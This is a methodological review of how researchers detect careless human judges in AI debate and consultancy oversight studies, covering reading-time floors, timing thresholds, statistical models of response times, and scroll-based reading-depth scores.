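# Behavioral indicators of judge disengagement in AI debate and consultancy studies

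## What judges do in debate and consultancy studies, and what counts as disengagement

Judge disengagement is a data quality problem in studies that test whether people can supervise AI systems by reading arguments. In these studies, a person called the judge reads arguments about a question and decides which answer is correct, and researchers count how often judges are right. A judge who barely reads still produces a verdict, and that verdict looks like any other in the data. Researchers therefore look for indicators of disengagement, which are behaviors that the study software records, such as the time a judge spends on a page, how far the judge scrolls, or the answer to a question that any attentive reader should get right.

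The studies are part of research on scalable oversight, or how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. They reasoned that a lie should be harder to defend than to refute, so two equally capable systems arguing against each other would expose errors that the judge could not find alone.

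### The two protocols

A protocol is the set of rules by which a judge receives arguments. In a debate protocol, two debaters argue for opposing answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a version that later studies adapted. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge began by stating how probable each of two answers seemed. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim. The judge could ask questions, revised the probabilities each round, and chose when to stop.

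In a consultancy, the judge deals with one adviser, who argues for a single answer. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues gave the adviser twice the space of a debater, so that consultancy and debate rounds contained about the same amount of text. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and may reward answers that only sound true.

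Judges have to do more of the checking in a consultancy than in a debate, where an opponent has a strong incentive to point out what is wrong with a claim. A consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has to find the flaws by asking for evidence that the adviser would prefer to leave out. The same lapse of effort may therefore do more damage in a consultancy.

Judges also have less to do in some protocols than in others. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared interactive sessions, in which the judge writes between rounds, with static ones, in which the judge reads a finished transcript and gives one verdict. Accuracy in debate was the same in both, but static sessions leave less evidence of what the judge did because the judge writes nothing until the end.

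### The main studies with human judges

In an early study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges search the story for a few minutes, with or without written arguments for both answers. The arguments did not help. Michael and colleagues later withheld the story from judges. Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points when the debaters were human, but there was no detectable difference when the AI model GPT-4 replaced them. Khan and colleagues found a ten-point advantage for debate with AI debaters that they had optimized to persuade.

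Studies since 2025 have used larger groups of online participants and other kinds of question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had no consultancy arm and tested whether rhetorical tricks sway the judge of a debate about a detective story.

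| Study | Judges | What they read | Access to source text | Pay | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | 16 freelancers from Upwork | Human-written arguments, counter-arguments and story excerpts | Yes, within a limit of 5 minutes per judgment | Bonus or penalty per answer, scaled by confidence | Arguments did not improve accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | 19 New York University employees, mostly student debaters | Live exchanges of about 1,000 words with verified quotations | No | Hourly, whatever the score | Human debaters: debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
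| Khan and colleagues (2024) | 21 annotators from the platform Pareto | Three rounds of AI argument, at most 900 words, with verified quotations | No | No rate in the main text | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%, no transcript 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | 68 US participants from Prolific | Three rounds of AI argument citing web sources | No set text | About $16 an hour for the screening survey | Debate 70.1%, consultancy 60.0% |
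| Liu and colleagues (October 2026) | 369 participants from Prolific | Six-turn AI debates | No | $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if correct | Rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side using them |
| Carro and colleagues (October 2026) | 507 participants from Prolific, across five experiments | Three rounds of AI argument, at most 100 words per debater per turn | No set text; outside sources forbidden | On average £11.48 an hour (consultancy) and £16.93 (main debate arm) | Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%; consultancy made no significant difference (51.25% to 48.75%) |

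Michael and colleagues used judges they employed and, in some cases, members of their own team. Liu and colleagues paid strangers for 15 minutes each. It seems reasonable to expect the strangers to disengage and give careless verdicts more often, although none of the six studies compares the two arrangements.

### How careless verdicts distort a comparison

Studies measure the judge's verdict because that is what debate would supply in practice. If developers train AI systems to win debates, the judge's verdicts determine the reward, so a wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater. Researchers therefore choose questions with known answers and report the share of verdicts that are correct.

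Let *a* be the accuracy of judges who read and weigh the arguments, and *c* the share of verdicts that are guesses. With two possible answers a guess is right half the time, so the study will observe an accuracy of

(1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × 0.5.

When *c* is the same under both protocols, the difference in accuracy between them is multiplied by (1 − *c*). Suppose attentive judges would reach 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. If one verdict in five is a guess, observed accuracy will be 77.2% and 69.2%, a gap of eight points instead of ten. Detecting the smaller gap equally well will take more than one and a half times as many judgments.

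Unequal guessing is worse, since it can create a difference between the protocols or hide one. If attentive judges would reach 80% accuracy under either protocol, but a quarter of the consultancy verdicts are guesses and none of the debate verdicts are, debate will appear 7.5 points more accurate. If attentive judges would reach 84% under debate and 74% under consultancy, the gap will disappear if about 29% of the debate verdicts are guesses and none of the consultancy verdicts are.

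There are reasons to expect some inequality between the debate and consultancy groups. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with human debaters, consultancies lasted four rounds on average and debates lasted 2.7. Carro and colleagues paid noticeably less per hour in the consultancy arm than in the main debate arm. These differences show that the two groups worked under different conditions, but not that judges slackened.

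Careless judging pulls accuracy toward 50% only if the judge also knows nothing about the question. Judges know almost nothing about fiction they haven't read. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. Judges know more about claims about the world, and those that Rahman and colleagues recruited were right 63.2% of the time before the debate began. A judge who ignores the debate and repeats their first answer pulls final accuracy toward that figure and the measured improvement toward zero.

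### Four steps from the screen to the verdict

Disengagement means giving a verdict after reading or weighing the arguments less than the judge could have and less than the task required. A judge who could not have done more is not disengaged, nor is one who skipped work the task did not require.

A judge gets from the arguments to a verdict in four steps: the text appears on the judge's screen, the judge reads it, the judge weighs it by comparing the arguments and considering which has better support, and the judge reaches a verdict based on that weighing. Disengagement is a failure to read or weigh the arguments, the two steps that software observes least well.

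Time on a page and scrolling are evidence about the first step, reading. They can show that a judge did not read a text, if it was on screen too briefly for anyone to have read it, but they cannot confirm that the judge did. In the interface that Liu and colleagues built, for example, judges had to open each turn in order, wait for a short countdown and click to mark the turn as read. The countdown guarantees only that the turn was open for a minimum time, and the click is the judge's own report of having read it.

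Comprehension questions give evidence about the second step, but only for the passage that contains the answer. Liu and colleagues asked about events in the story, for example the disappearance of a necklace, which a judge could learn about from the opening turn alone. Passing an attention check unrelated to the arguments, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, shows that the participant read the questionnaire but gives little evidence of whether they followed the debate.

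Checking a quotation or asking a debater a pointed question is evidence that a judge is reading the arguments and, often, has begun to weigh them, because the judge has singled out a claim as open to doubt. Changes in the judge's stated probabilities from round to round are similar evidence. So are written reasons, although a judge can write a reason after choosing an answer on other grounds.

Written reasons are also the main way to observe the fourth step. Khan and colleagues read the explanations behind every wrong verdict in their test set and found a few in which the judge had argued for one answer and clicked the other. These misclicks contributed to 4% of the wrong verdicts in debate and 3% in consultancy. The judges had reasoned about the question, so it would be a mistake to call them disengaged.

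### Inability, bias, fatigue and early stopping

A judge may read every word and still lack the evidence needed for a correct verdict. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of each wrong verdict in their sessions with human debaters, allowing several causes per verdict. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 74%. This is a failure of ability, and more effort would not always have prevented it.

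Both teams used a separate tag for inattentiveness, chiefly for judges who missed a clear argument or key evidence. Michael and colleagues applied it to 38% of wrong debate verdicts and 20% of wrong consultancy verdicts; Khan and colleagues applied it to 25% and 11%. Because debate judges made fewer mistakes, the rates are close as a share of all verdicts: roughly 6% in debate and 5% in consultancy for Michael and colleagues, and 3% and 2% for Khan and colleagues. Even these rates are uncertain measures of disengagement, since they exclude careless verdicts that happened to be right, and a judge can miss an argument because it was hard to follow.

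A biased judge reads the arguments but gives weight to the wrong things. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of a debate to include, for example, professional-sounding jargon or an extra supporting reason, verdicts moved toward that side. Disengagement can also push verdicts in one direction, because a judge who has stopped reading may favor whoever spoke first instead of guessing at random. In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side opened the debate and 41% when it spoke second, but the verdicts alone are not enough to tell how much of that difference came from skimming.

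Fatigue is one cause of disengagement. In the debate phase of Rahman and colleagues' study, judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each, at about 11 minutes per debate, for a total of more than an hour and a half. Liu and colleagues gave each judge a single debate after a short practice round. The label "disengaged" should therefore apply to individual verdicts rather than to judges, since someone may judge the first debate carefully but not the eighth.

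Early stopping is harder to classify. When the judge controls the length of the session, deciding when to stop is part of the task, and a judge who stops early may have reasonably decided that another round would add little.

### Five test cases

A judge may go straight to the highlighted quotations, find one that settles the question, and answer in well under the usual time. This approach is common. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. In a debate, such a judge is not disengaged, provided they also looked at the opponent's reply, and a flag based on time alone would be a false alarm. The same conduct is more doubtful in a consultancy, where the judge should ask at least one question because a dishonest adviser can choose a genuine but misleading quotation and there is no opponent to supply the passage that corrects it.

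A second judge reads all three rounds at a normal pace, could pass any test on their content, and then picks an answer at random. This judge is disengaged, but no measure of time, scrolling or comprehension will show it. A vague explanation might show it, as might probabilities that stay at 50% while strong evidence comes in. This kind of disengagement borders on bias. Several judges surveyed by Parrish and colleagues reported choosing the answer with the more detailed argument. That is a poor rule, but a judge who applies it after reading both arguments has compared them in some way.

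The third judge opens the transcript, goes to lunch, and returns an hour later to answer. The recorded time does not measure effort, because the judge did nothing during that hour except open the transcript. Whether the judge is disengaged depends on what happened after lunch. Long times should not count as proof of care, and an average that includes them will be misleading. Parrish and colleagues' limit of five minutes per judgment would have prevented this problem. Michael and colleagues let participants log in and take their turns at any time, so the hours between turns could not have measured effort.

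A fourth judge pastes the transcript into a chatbot and submits its answer, although Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots or other outside sources. This judge is disengaged under the definition because they could have read and weighed the transcript themselves but left that to the chatbot. A participant who asks a chatbot to explain one technical term and then decides alone has broken the rule but is not disengaged. Submitting a chatbot's answers moves accuracy toward the chatbot's own accuracy, whereas guessing moves it toward 50%. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges, which reached 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy, against 88% and 78% for people. If their human judges had secretly relied on such models, accuracy would have fallen and the advantage of debate would have more than doubled. On the claims that Carro and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4 was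 right about 79% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 57.6% for people, so the same cheating there would have made people look like better judges than they were.

The fifth judge ends the debate after one round because further rounds cost money. This is sensible early stopping if the judge has weighed the first round and reasonably expects the next to be worth less than its price. Michael and colleagues deducted points from the judge's score for each further round, without reducing the wage, so that judges would stop when little remained to learn. They also found that in 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Some of those judges may have underestimated how much they would learn from a rebuttal, which is an error of judgment, and others may have wanted to finish. The number of rounds doesn't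 distinguish these cases, but the probability the judge stated on stopping is more informative. A judge who stopped at 95% apparently thought the matter settled, while stopping at 55% needs some other explanation, such as debaters who had run out of new evidence.

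## Response time and reading speed

Response time is the simplest indicator of disengagement to collect, because survey software records it automatically. Very short times are the easiest to interpret, because longer ones depend on transcript length, question difficulty and whatever else the judge was doing, as well as on effort.

### Calculating a time floor

A time floor is the shortest time in which a judge could have read the text. Researchers need two numbers to calculate it, the length of the text and the fastest reading rate they consider plausible:

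minimum seconds = 60 × words ÷ fastest plausible reading rate.

Reading a 600-word transcript at 400 words per minute takes 90 seconds. A judge who answers sooner almost certainly skipped something. Judges also have to read the question, compare the two answers and click, so a verdict based on a full reading will normally take longer.

Liu and colleagues used two different reading rates in the same study. They set the countdown on each turn by assuming 600 words per minute. Over a whole debate, the countdowns added up to about 61 seconds for the shortest text and 83 seconds for the longest, which implies roughly 610 to 830 words. After collecting the data, they removed every judge whose estimated reading rate was 400 words per minute or more, a rule that was not in their preregistration.

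At 400 words per minute, the shortest debate takes about 92 seconds to read and the longest about 125. The countdown prevented judges from finishing these debates in under 61 and 83 seconds, respectively, so the cap could exclude only judges who took 61 to 92 seconds on the shortest or 83 to 125 on the longest. The cap excluded 29 of 400 judges, or about 7%.

This window is narrow, and a judge can fall outside it without reading anything. Someone who clicks as soon as each countdown ends will have a rate near 600, which exceeds the cap. But an extra five to seven seconds on each of a debate's six turns is enough to bring the rate below 400, and a judge who glances at a phone between clicks could easily take that long.

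The countdown also makes skimming harder to detect. A judge who would otherwise have clicked through the whole debate in 15 seconds is recorded at over a minute. The figure of 29 is therefore a poor guide to how many judges would have skimmed if the interface had allowed it.

### The cap and the evidence on reading rates

Liu and colleagues chose 400 words per minute as the top of the 200 to 400 range that they say Brysbaert reports as typical for silent reading. The review they cite, *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), gives lower figures. Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English at an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute.

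So the study misreports the review. A range of 200 to 400 words per minute looks more like the older estimates that Brysbaert found too high. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes Brysbaert's warning that even 300 is an unrealistic target for most people.

The mistake makes the cap lenient. A rate of 400 is 54% above the average for fiction and 68% above the average for non-fiction, so it is unlikely that many of the 29 judges had read every word. The cost is that the cap misses a good deal of skipping. Software calculates a reading rate from the words shown, including any that the judge skipped. If a judge normally reads at *r* words per minute and simply skips part of the text, the measured rate reaches 400 only when the skipped share is at least

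1 − *r* ÷ 400.

A judge who reads at 238 words per minute, the average for non-fiction, could skip about 40% of the debate and still have a measured rate of about 400 words per minute. A slower reader could skip more. For example, a judge who normally reads English at 180 words per minute could skip half the debate and have a measured rate of only 360. Brysbaert found that older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly. Liu and colleagues required fluency in English, but their participants lived in 35 countries, and only 21% lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

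A cap of 300 would catch more skipping, but it would remove some people who do read that fast. The table shows how much the choice of cap matters for transcripts of typical debate-study lengths. The figures for Khan and colleagues assume three rounds with the shortest and longest arguments they allowed, 70 and 150 words.

| Transcript | Words | Seconds at 600 wpm | Seconds at 400 wpm | Seconds at 300 wpm | Seconds at the non-fiction average (238 wpm) |
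|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, shortest debate | 420 | 42 | 63 | 84 | 106 |
| Carro and colleagues, longest debate | 600 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 151 |
| Liu and colleagues, shortest debate | 610 | 61 | 92 | 122 | 154 |
| Liu and colleagues, longest debate | 830 | 83 | 125 | 166 | 209 |
| Khan and colleagues, longest debate | 900 | 90 | 135 | 180 | 227 |
| Michael and colleagues, typical session | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 252 |

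### How long good judges took in a pilot

Researchers can also time people who are known to judge well, as Parrish and colleagues did before their main study of two-turn debate. They hired 32 judges and showed them either arguments with excerpts from the story or the excerpts alone. Each judge gave a first verdict on this material and a second after the counter-arguments, with no time limit and without seeing the full story. The judge then had up to five minutes with the story before giving a third verdict.

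The team kept the 16 judges who performed best once they had seen the story, and calculated typical times from those judges only.

| Judgment | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening material | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| After the counter-arguments | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| With the story available | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

The team used these times to set an upper limit of five minutes per judgment. Judges in the main study would see the arguments and the story together, so the team added the third quartile for the opening arguments to the third quartile for the story, which gave 296 seconds.

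The lower quartiles are useful for setting a minimum response time. A quarter of these judges' first verdicts took 49 seconds or less, and a quarter of their verdicts with the story available took 54 seconds or less. A rule that treats such times as careless would have flagged many verdicts from the people the team considered its best judges. However, Parrish and colleagues selected the 16 judges for accuracy, and accurate judges are not always careful. The times also come from texts of a particular length, so other studies should not copy them unchanged.

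### Thresholds based on the judges' own times

Many studies lack a word count or include tasks other than reading. In these studies, researchers usually flag participants who were fast compared with the other participants or with a trial run.

The simplest rule flags anyone who finishes in less than a set share of the median time. MeasuringU, a firm that researches how people use websites and software, removed participants who took less than 25% of the median time for a task, then compared those between 25% and 50% with the rest. The middle group was 4% to 16% of participants, depending on the task. Only 20 of 74 comparisons between the two groups showed a statistically significant difference, though that is more than chance would produce. Pew Research Center flagged people who finished a survey in under three minutes when the median was seven, or about 43% of the median. This rule flagged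 1.5% of 62,639 respondents.

A cutoff set as a share of the median time can flag too many verdicts. For the third verdict in the pilot, half the median was 58.5 seconds and the first quartile was 54 seconds, so a cutoff at half the median would have flagged at least a quarter of those verdicts, all of them from the selected judges.

A second kind of rule takes account of how widely times vary. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, ran experiments in which people wrote stories about policy risks with help from AI. They preregistered a rule that excluded anyone who finished faster than three scaled median absolute deviations below the median for their condition. To find the median absolute deviation, researchers take each person's distance from the median and then find the median of those distances. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as a standard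 deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The threshold is then

median − 3 × 1.4826 × median absolute deviation.

Very slow participants barely affect the median absolute deviation, whereas a single person who leaves the page open overnight can inflate the standard deviation. But times can't be negative, and they have a long tail on the slow side. The rule can flag fast participants only if the median absolute deviation is less than about 22% of the median, because otherwise the threshold falls below zero seconds.

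All three sets of pilot times fail that condition. For the first verdict, the quartiles are 24 seconds below the median and 28 seconds above it, so the median absolute deviation must lie between those two figures. Even if it is 24 seconds, the threshold is minus 34 seconds, and a judge who answered instantly would have passed. Applying the same rule to the logarithms of the times gives a usable threshold of between 12 and 17 seconds. The rule is better suited to whole sessions, because times for a whole study tend to vary proportionally less than times for a single verdict, particularly when part of the task has a set length, as the writing did in two of the three conditions that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared.

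Using each condition's own median is sensible when the conditions differ in length, as debate and consultancy may. But if many consultancy judges skim, the consultancy median will fall, and so will the threshold. Any threshold that depends on the median assumes that most judges in the group made an effort.

Another option is to flag a fixed percentage. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examined the fastest 5% of participants in each part of a survey. For the main section, which had two moral dilemmas, the cutoff was 115.6 seconds. A rule like this flags 5% of participants however many skimmed. Of the 108 people below the cutoff in the main section, a third had written an explanation or comment, as had more than half of those below the cutoffs in the training and background sections. A comment does not prove that someone read carefully, but it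 is hard to call these people disengaged based on speed alone.

Researchers can also set a minimum completion time by doing the task themselves. For *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026), the researchers repeatedly completed their own study as fast as they could while still watching the instructional material, and set the minimum at eight minutes. This includes clicking and answering as well as reading. People who wrote the questions can answer them faster than newcomers can, so a minimum set this way is probably low.

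Some studies do not state their threshold. Carro and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished "in a short time, following Prolific's recommendation". According to *Why was my submission rejected?*, Prolific's help page for participants, the platform flags submissions that are unrealistically far below the study's median time. Without a specific cutoff, readers cannot apply the same rule elsewhere. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, but readers cannot tell how many people the speed rule removed because the difference also includes failed checks and other exclusions.

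### Fitting two groups to the times

Researchers can estimate a cutoff from the data, rather than choose one in advance, by fitting a statistical model with two groups of judges, those who read and those who skimmed. They use the logarithms of the times, which shortens the long tail of slow judges, and assume that these form a bell curve within each group. Fitting the model gives estimates of the center and spread of each curve and the share of judges in each group. From these estimates, researchers can calculate the probability that a judge with a given time belongs to the faster group and set the cutoff where that probability is 50%.

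Suppose that 20% of judges skim, with a median time of 40 seconds, and 80% read, with a median of 180 seconds. If the natural logarithms of the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups, the threshold at which a judge is equally likely to have skimmed or read is about 73 seconds. The probability of skimming is 87% for a judge who took 60 seconds and about 20% for one who took 85 seconds.

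Researchers have some reason to expect two groups, since Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have "gears" other than reading and scanning. However, one judge may read the opening arguments and scan the rest, producing a time between the two curves. The procedure will also return two groups when only one exists, for instance if the times are still skewed after taking logarithms. Before trusting the threshold, researchers should plot the times and look for two separate peaks. When transcripts differ in length, they should fit the model to time per word. Otherwise, the faster group may just be the judges who received short transcripts.

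### Response-time effort

Educational testing has dealt with the same problem for longer. Students who take a test that does not affect their grades sometimes click through it, and their scores then understate what they know. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, proposed a measure for tests taken on a computer. Each item has a time threshold, set so low that nobody could have read the item and worked out an answer. A response below the threshold counts as a rapid guess, and a slower one counts as a real attempt. The measure is the share of items that the person attempted:

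response-time effort = number of responses slower than the threshold ÷ total number of items.

Someone who rushes 5 items out of 50 has a response-time effort of 0.9.

Wise and Kong also had a way to check the thresholds. If rapid answers are guesses, their accuracy should be at chance, which is 25% with four options. Higher accuracy suggests that some of the flagged people had read the item and that the threshold is too high. This check makes response-time effort easier to defend than a time limit alone, because researchers can use the data to tell when a threshold is wrong.

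In debate studies, response-time effort works best when each judge gives many verdicts. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the main test, about 45 each, which is enough for a meaningful score per judge. Liu and colleagues gave each judge a single debate, as did Carro and colleagues. With one debate, response-time effort can only be 0 or 1, so it adds no information beyond an ordinary flag.

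Checking rapid verdicts against chance works only if engaged judges do much better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of debates, so a group of rapid verdicts at 50% would stand out. But the judges Liu and colleagues kept were right only about 52% of the time, so careful and careless verdicts would look much the same. The 29 judges above the cap are also too few to test. If all of them had guessed, their accuracy could easily have been anywhere from 32% to 68%.

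Chance is also the wrong comparison if careless judges repeat their first answer instead of guessing. In Carro and colleagues' main debate arm, such verdicts would be right about 41% of the time, and a researcher expecting 50% might not recognize them as careless. When a study records a first answer, it is more useful to check how often rapid verdicts repeat it. In consultancy, the adviser is right half the time, so a judge who always accepts the adviser's answer will be too. An accuracy of 50% could therefore reflect either guessing or automatic agreement, and researchers need to check how often rapid judges side with the adviser to tell the two apart.

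### Why a quick verdict can be a careful one

A floor based on reading rates makes no assumption about how people reach decisions, but thresholds based on the median assume that faster verdicts are less careful. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of how people choose between two options, shows why that assumption can be wrong.

In the model, a person collects evidence until there is enough to decide. The running total starts at zero. On average it moves toward the correct answer at a rate *v*, called the drift, and it also fluctuates at random, with a variance of one per unit of time. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches +*a* and the wrong one if it reaches −*a*. A large *a* describes a careful judge, who wants more evidence before deciding. A large *v* describes a clear debate, in which the evidence builds up quickly. The model gives

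mean time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*)

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*av*)),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 toward 1 as *av* increases. The table gives the results for careful and careless judges on clear and unclear debates, with time in arbitrary units.

| Judge | Debate | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (*a* = 2) | Clear (*v* = 3) | 0.67 | Over 99.9% |
| Careless (*a* = 1) | Clear (*v* = 3) | 0.33 | 99.8% |
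| Careful (*a* = 2) | Unclear (*v* = 0.5) | 3.05 | 88% |
| Careless (*a* = 1) | Unclear (*v* = 0.5) | 0.92 | 73% |

The careful judge takes 0.67 units on the clear debate, and the careless judge takes 0.92 on the unclear one. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the careful judge and pass the careless one. Even a judge who takes in no evidence can be slower than the careful judge on the clear debate. As the drift approaches zero, the mean time approaches *a*², so a judge with *a* = 1 takes 1 unit on average and is right half the time.

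Time is more informative when researchers compare judges of the same debate. In the table, the careful judge takes twice as long as the careless one if the debate is clear, and more than three times as long if it is unclear. Few studies allow this comparison. Liu and colleagues planned for 20 judges on each unaltered debate but only five on each debate with a rhetorical trick, and a median of five judges' times is unreliable. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judge, so no two judges read the same text.

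The same problem affects comparisons between protocols. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 75% said that debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 19% saw no difference. If debates are easier, careful judges will tend to finish them sooner, and using the same time threshold for both protocols will flag careful judges as disengaged more often in debate than in consultancy.

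In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich and colleagues (2015) criticized studies of choice in general that took fast choices as a sign of intuition and slow choices as a sign of deliberation. People choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close, whichever kind of thinking they use. Krajbich and colleagues reanalyzed two sets of data and found that neither of the types of choice being compared was systematically faster once they accounted for the strength of people's preferences. By changing the options on offer, they could also reproduce, remove or reverse a reported link between speed and selfishness. By the same reasoning, a finding that judges decide faster in debate would not show that they think less.

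The numbers in the table should not be taken literally, because researchers developed the drift-diffusion model mainly for choices that take a second or two. A debate judge spends minutes reading, and the evidence arrives in whatever order the debaters present it. The critique also doesn't rule out using a minimum reading time, since clear evidence may let a judge stop early but nobody can read 800 words in 30 seconds.

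### What else the clock records

A timer that runs from when a page opens until the judge leaves it includes everything in between, most obviously idle time. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment in which 54 of 255 participants took so long that they had apparently spread the study over several days. The researchers left those times out of the average (10.6 minutes) but kept the participants in the analysis because their behavior looked no different from that of the others.

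Idle time adds to a judge's recorded response time, so it can hide skimming from a minimum-time check but cannot cause the check to flag a careful reader. A Pew Research Center survey suggests that such missed cases may be common. Pew classified respondents as bogus if they gave meaningless answers or should not have been in the survey at all, and 87% of these respondents took longer than the three-minute cutoff. In the crowdsourced sample, their median time was 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else. One explanation Pew cites is that some of them read English poorly and worked on several tasks at once.

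An upper limit on time removes the longest breaks. *One at a Time?* (Hathaway, Kagan and Jones, 2026), a study of how emergency physicians take on patients, set its limit at three times the median of 829 seconds and excluded three people. The virtual reality study used a limit of 60 minutes to allow for slow participants and short interruptions. Neither limit would catch a judge who skims for 20 seconds and then spends two minutes answering a message. Software can handle some of these cases by pausing the timer when the judge switches to another browser tab, but it cannot detect when the judge looks away from the screen.

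Interactive sessions add waiting time. Khan and colleagues' system usually needed 30 to 60 seconds to write each new round, because the debaters had to respond to the judge's comments. A three-round session has two waits, which add one to two minutes. At 400 words per minute, the minimum reading time for their debates is between 63 and 135 seconds. A judge could spend most or all of that time waiting for text, and would then pass a check based on total time after reading almost nothing. Static sessions have no waits, so total times are not directly comparable between the two formats.

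Typing can also add to the recorded response time. Khan and colleagues required a written explanation with every verdict, and judges in interactive sessions also typed comments between rounds. Rahman and colleagues let judges put questions to the debaters and asked for a written justification at the end. At 40 words per minute, a 30-word explanation adds 45 seconds. If the timer includes typing, a judge who skims but types slowly may look more careful than one who reads everything and writes a single line. Debate and consultancy may also require different amounts of typing. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy judges questioned the adviser but debate judges read a finished transcript, so a single minimum completion time for the whole survey would have flagged debate judges more easily.

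Transcripts also differ in length, even within a protocol. Khan and colleagues allowed advisers 140 to 300 words per round, so one transcript could be more than twice as long as another. One of their earlier trials had a wider range, comparing arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. With two debaters and three rounds, the short transcripts would total about 480 to 660 words and the long ones 1,800 to 2,100. At 400 words per minute, the minimum reading times would be 72 to 99 seconds for the short version and 270 to 315 seconds for the long one.

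The amount of text also varies when judges can stop early, as they could in Michael and colleagues' study. One round of those debates came to about 250 words, which takes an average reader about a minute. A fixed floor of 90 seconds would therefore flag a judge who read the whole round at that speed and then stopped. Dividing the number of words each judge saw by the time spent on them avoids this error.

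Researchers can avoid most of the other problems by timing reading, waiting and writing separately. The reading timer would start when a new argument appears and stop when the judge begins to type or requests the next round. Reading time would still include any time the judge spends thinking about the argument, so a slow reader and a fast reader who stops to think could produce the same figure.

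## Scrolling and how much of the transcript was read

A record of what was on the screen, and when, can show roughly which parts of a transcript a judge spent time on. Total time does not show this, because a judge who spends two minutes on the opening statements and ten seconds on everything after them will still have an ordinary total.

### What a browser can record

A script in the study's web page can log every scroll, click, key press and mouse movement with a timestamp. To work out what was visible, the script also needs the position of each piece of text on the page. Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search*, saved the position of every search result on a phone and logged each scroll and zoom to reconstruct what was on the screen at any moment. In a debate study, the same method would show how long each turn was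 visible, the order in which the judge reached the turns, any returns to earlier turns, and scroll speed. Scroll speed is easiest to interpret in words per minute. For example, a judge who scrolls past a 120-word turn in three seconds is moving at 2,400 words per minute.

Browsers can also report when a window loses focus, which happens when the participant clicks on another window or tab, but this signal is unreliable. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged people doing small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that some browsers reported focus changes accurately while others reported nothing. In their three experiments, 28 of 390 submissions arrived without a usable log, so researchers should treat a missing log as missing data and not as a sign of carelessness. Even an accurate report doesn't show that a judge stopped reading, because a judge with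 two monitors can click on a notes window while the transcript stays in view.

Judges could also scroll up and down to look busy. Rzeszotarski and Kittur guarded against this by merging consecutive scrolls into a single event, so that long bursts of scrolling did not inflate the logged activity.

### A reading-depth score

A reading-depth score estimates how much of the transcript the judge could have read. Debate studies have no standard version, but researchers can build a simple one by applying a time floor to each turn separately. At 400 words per minute, for example, a 120-word turn needs 18 seconds. The judge gets full credit for a turn that was visible for at least that long and partial credit otherwise:

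credit = seconds visible ÷ seconds needed, up to a maximum of 1

reading depth = sum of (words × credit) ÷ total words.

The table applies this to an invented debate in which speakers A and B alternate.

| Turn | Speaker | Words | Seconds needed | Seconds visible | Credit | Words credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 140 | 21 | 40 | 1 | 140 |
| 2 | B | 140 | 21 | 28 | 1 | 140 |
| 3 | A | 120 | 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 60 |
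| 4 | B | 120 | 18 | 6 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 5 | A | 100 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 6 | B | 100 | 15 | 30 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | | 720 | 108 | 116 | | 500 |

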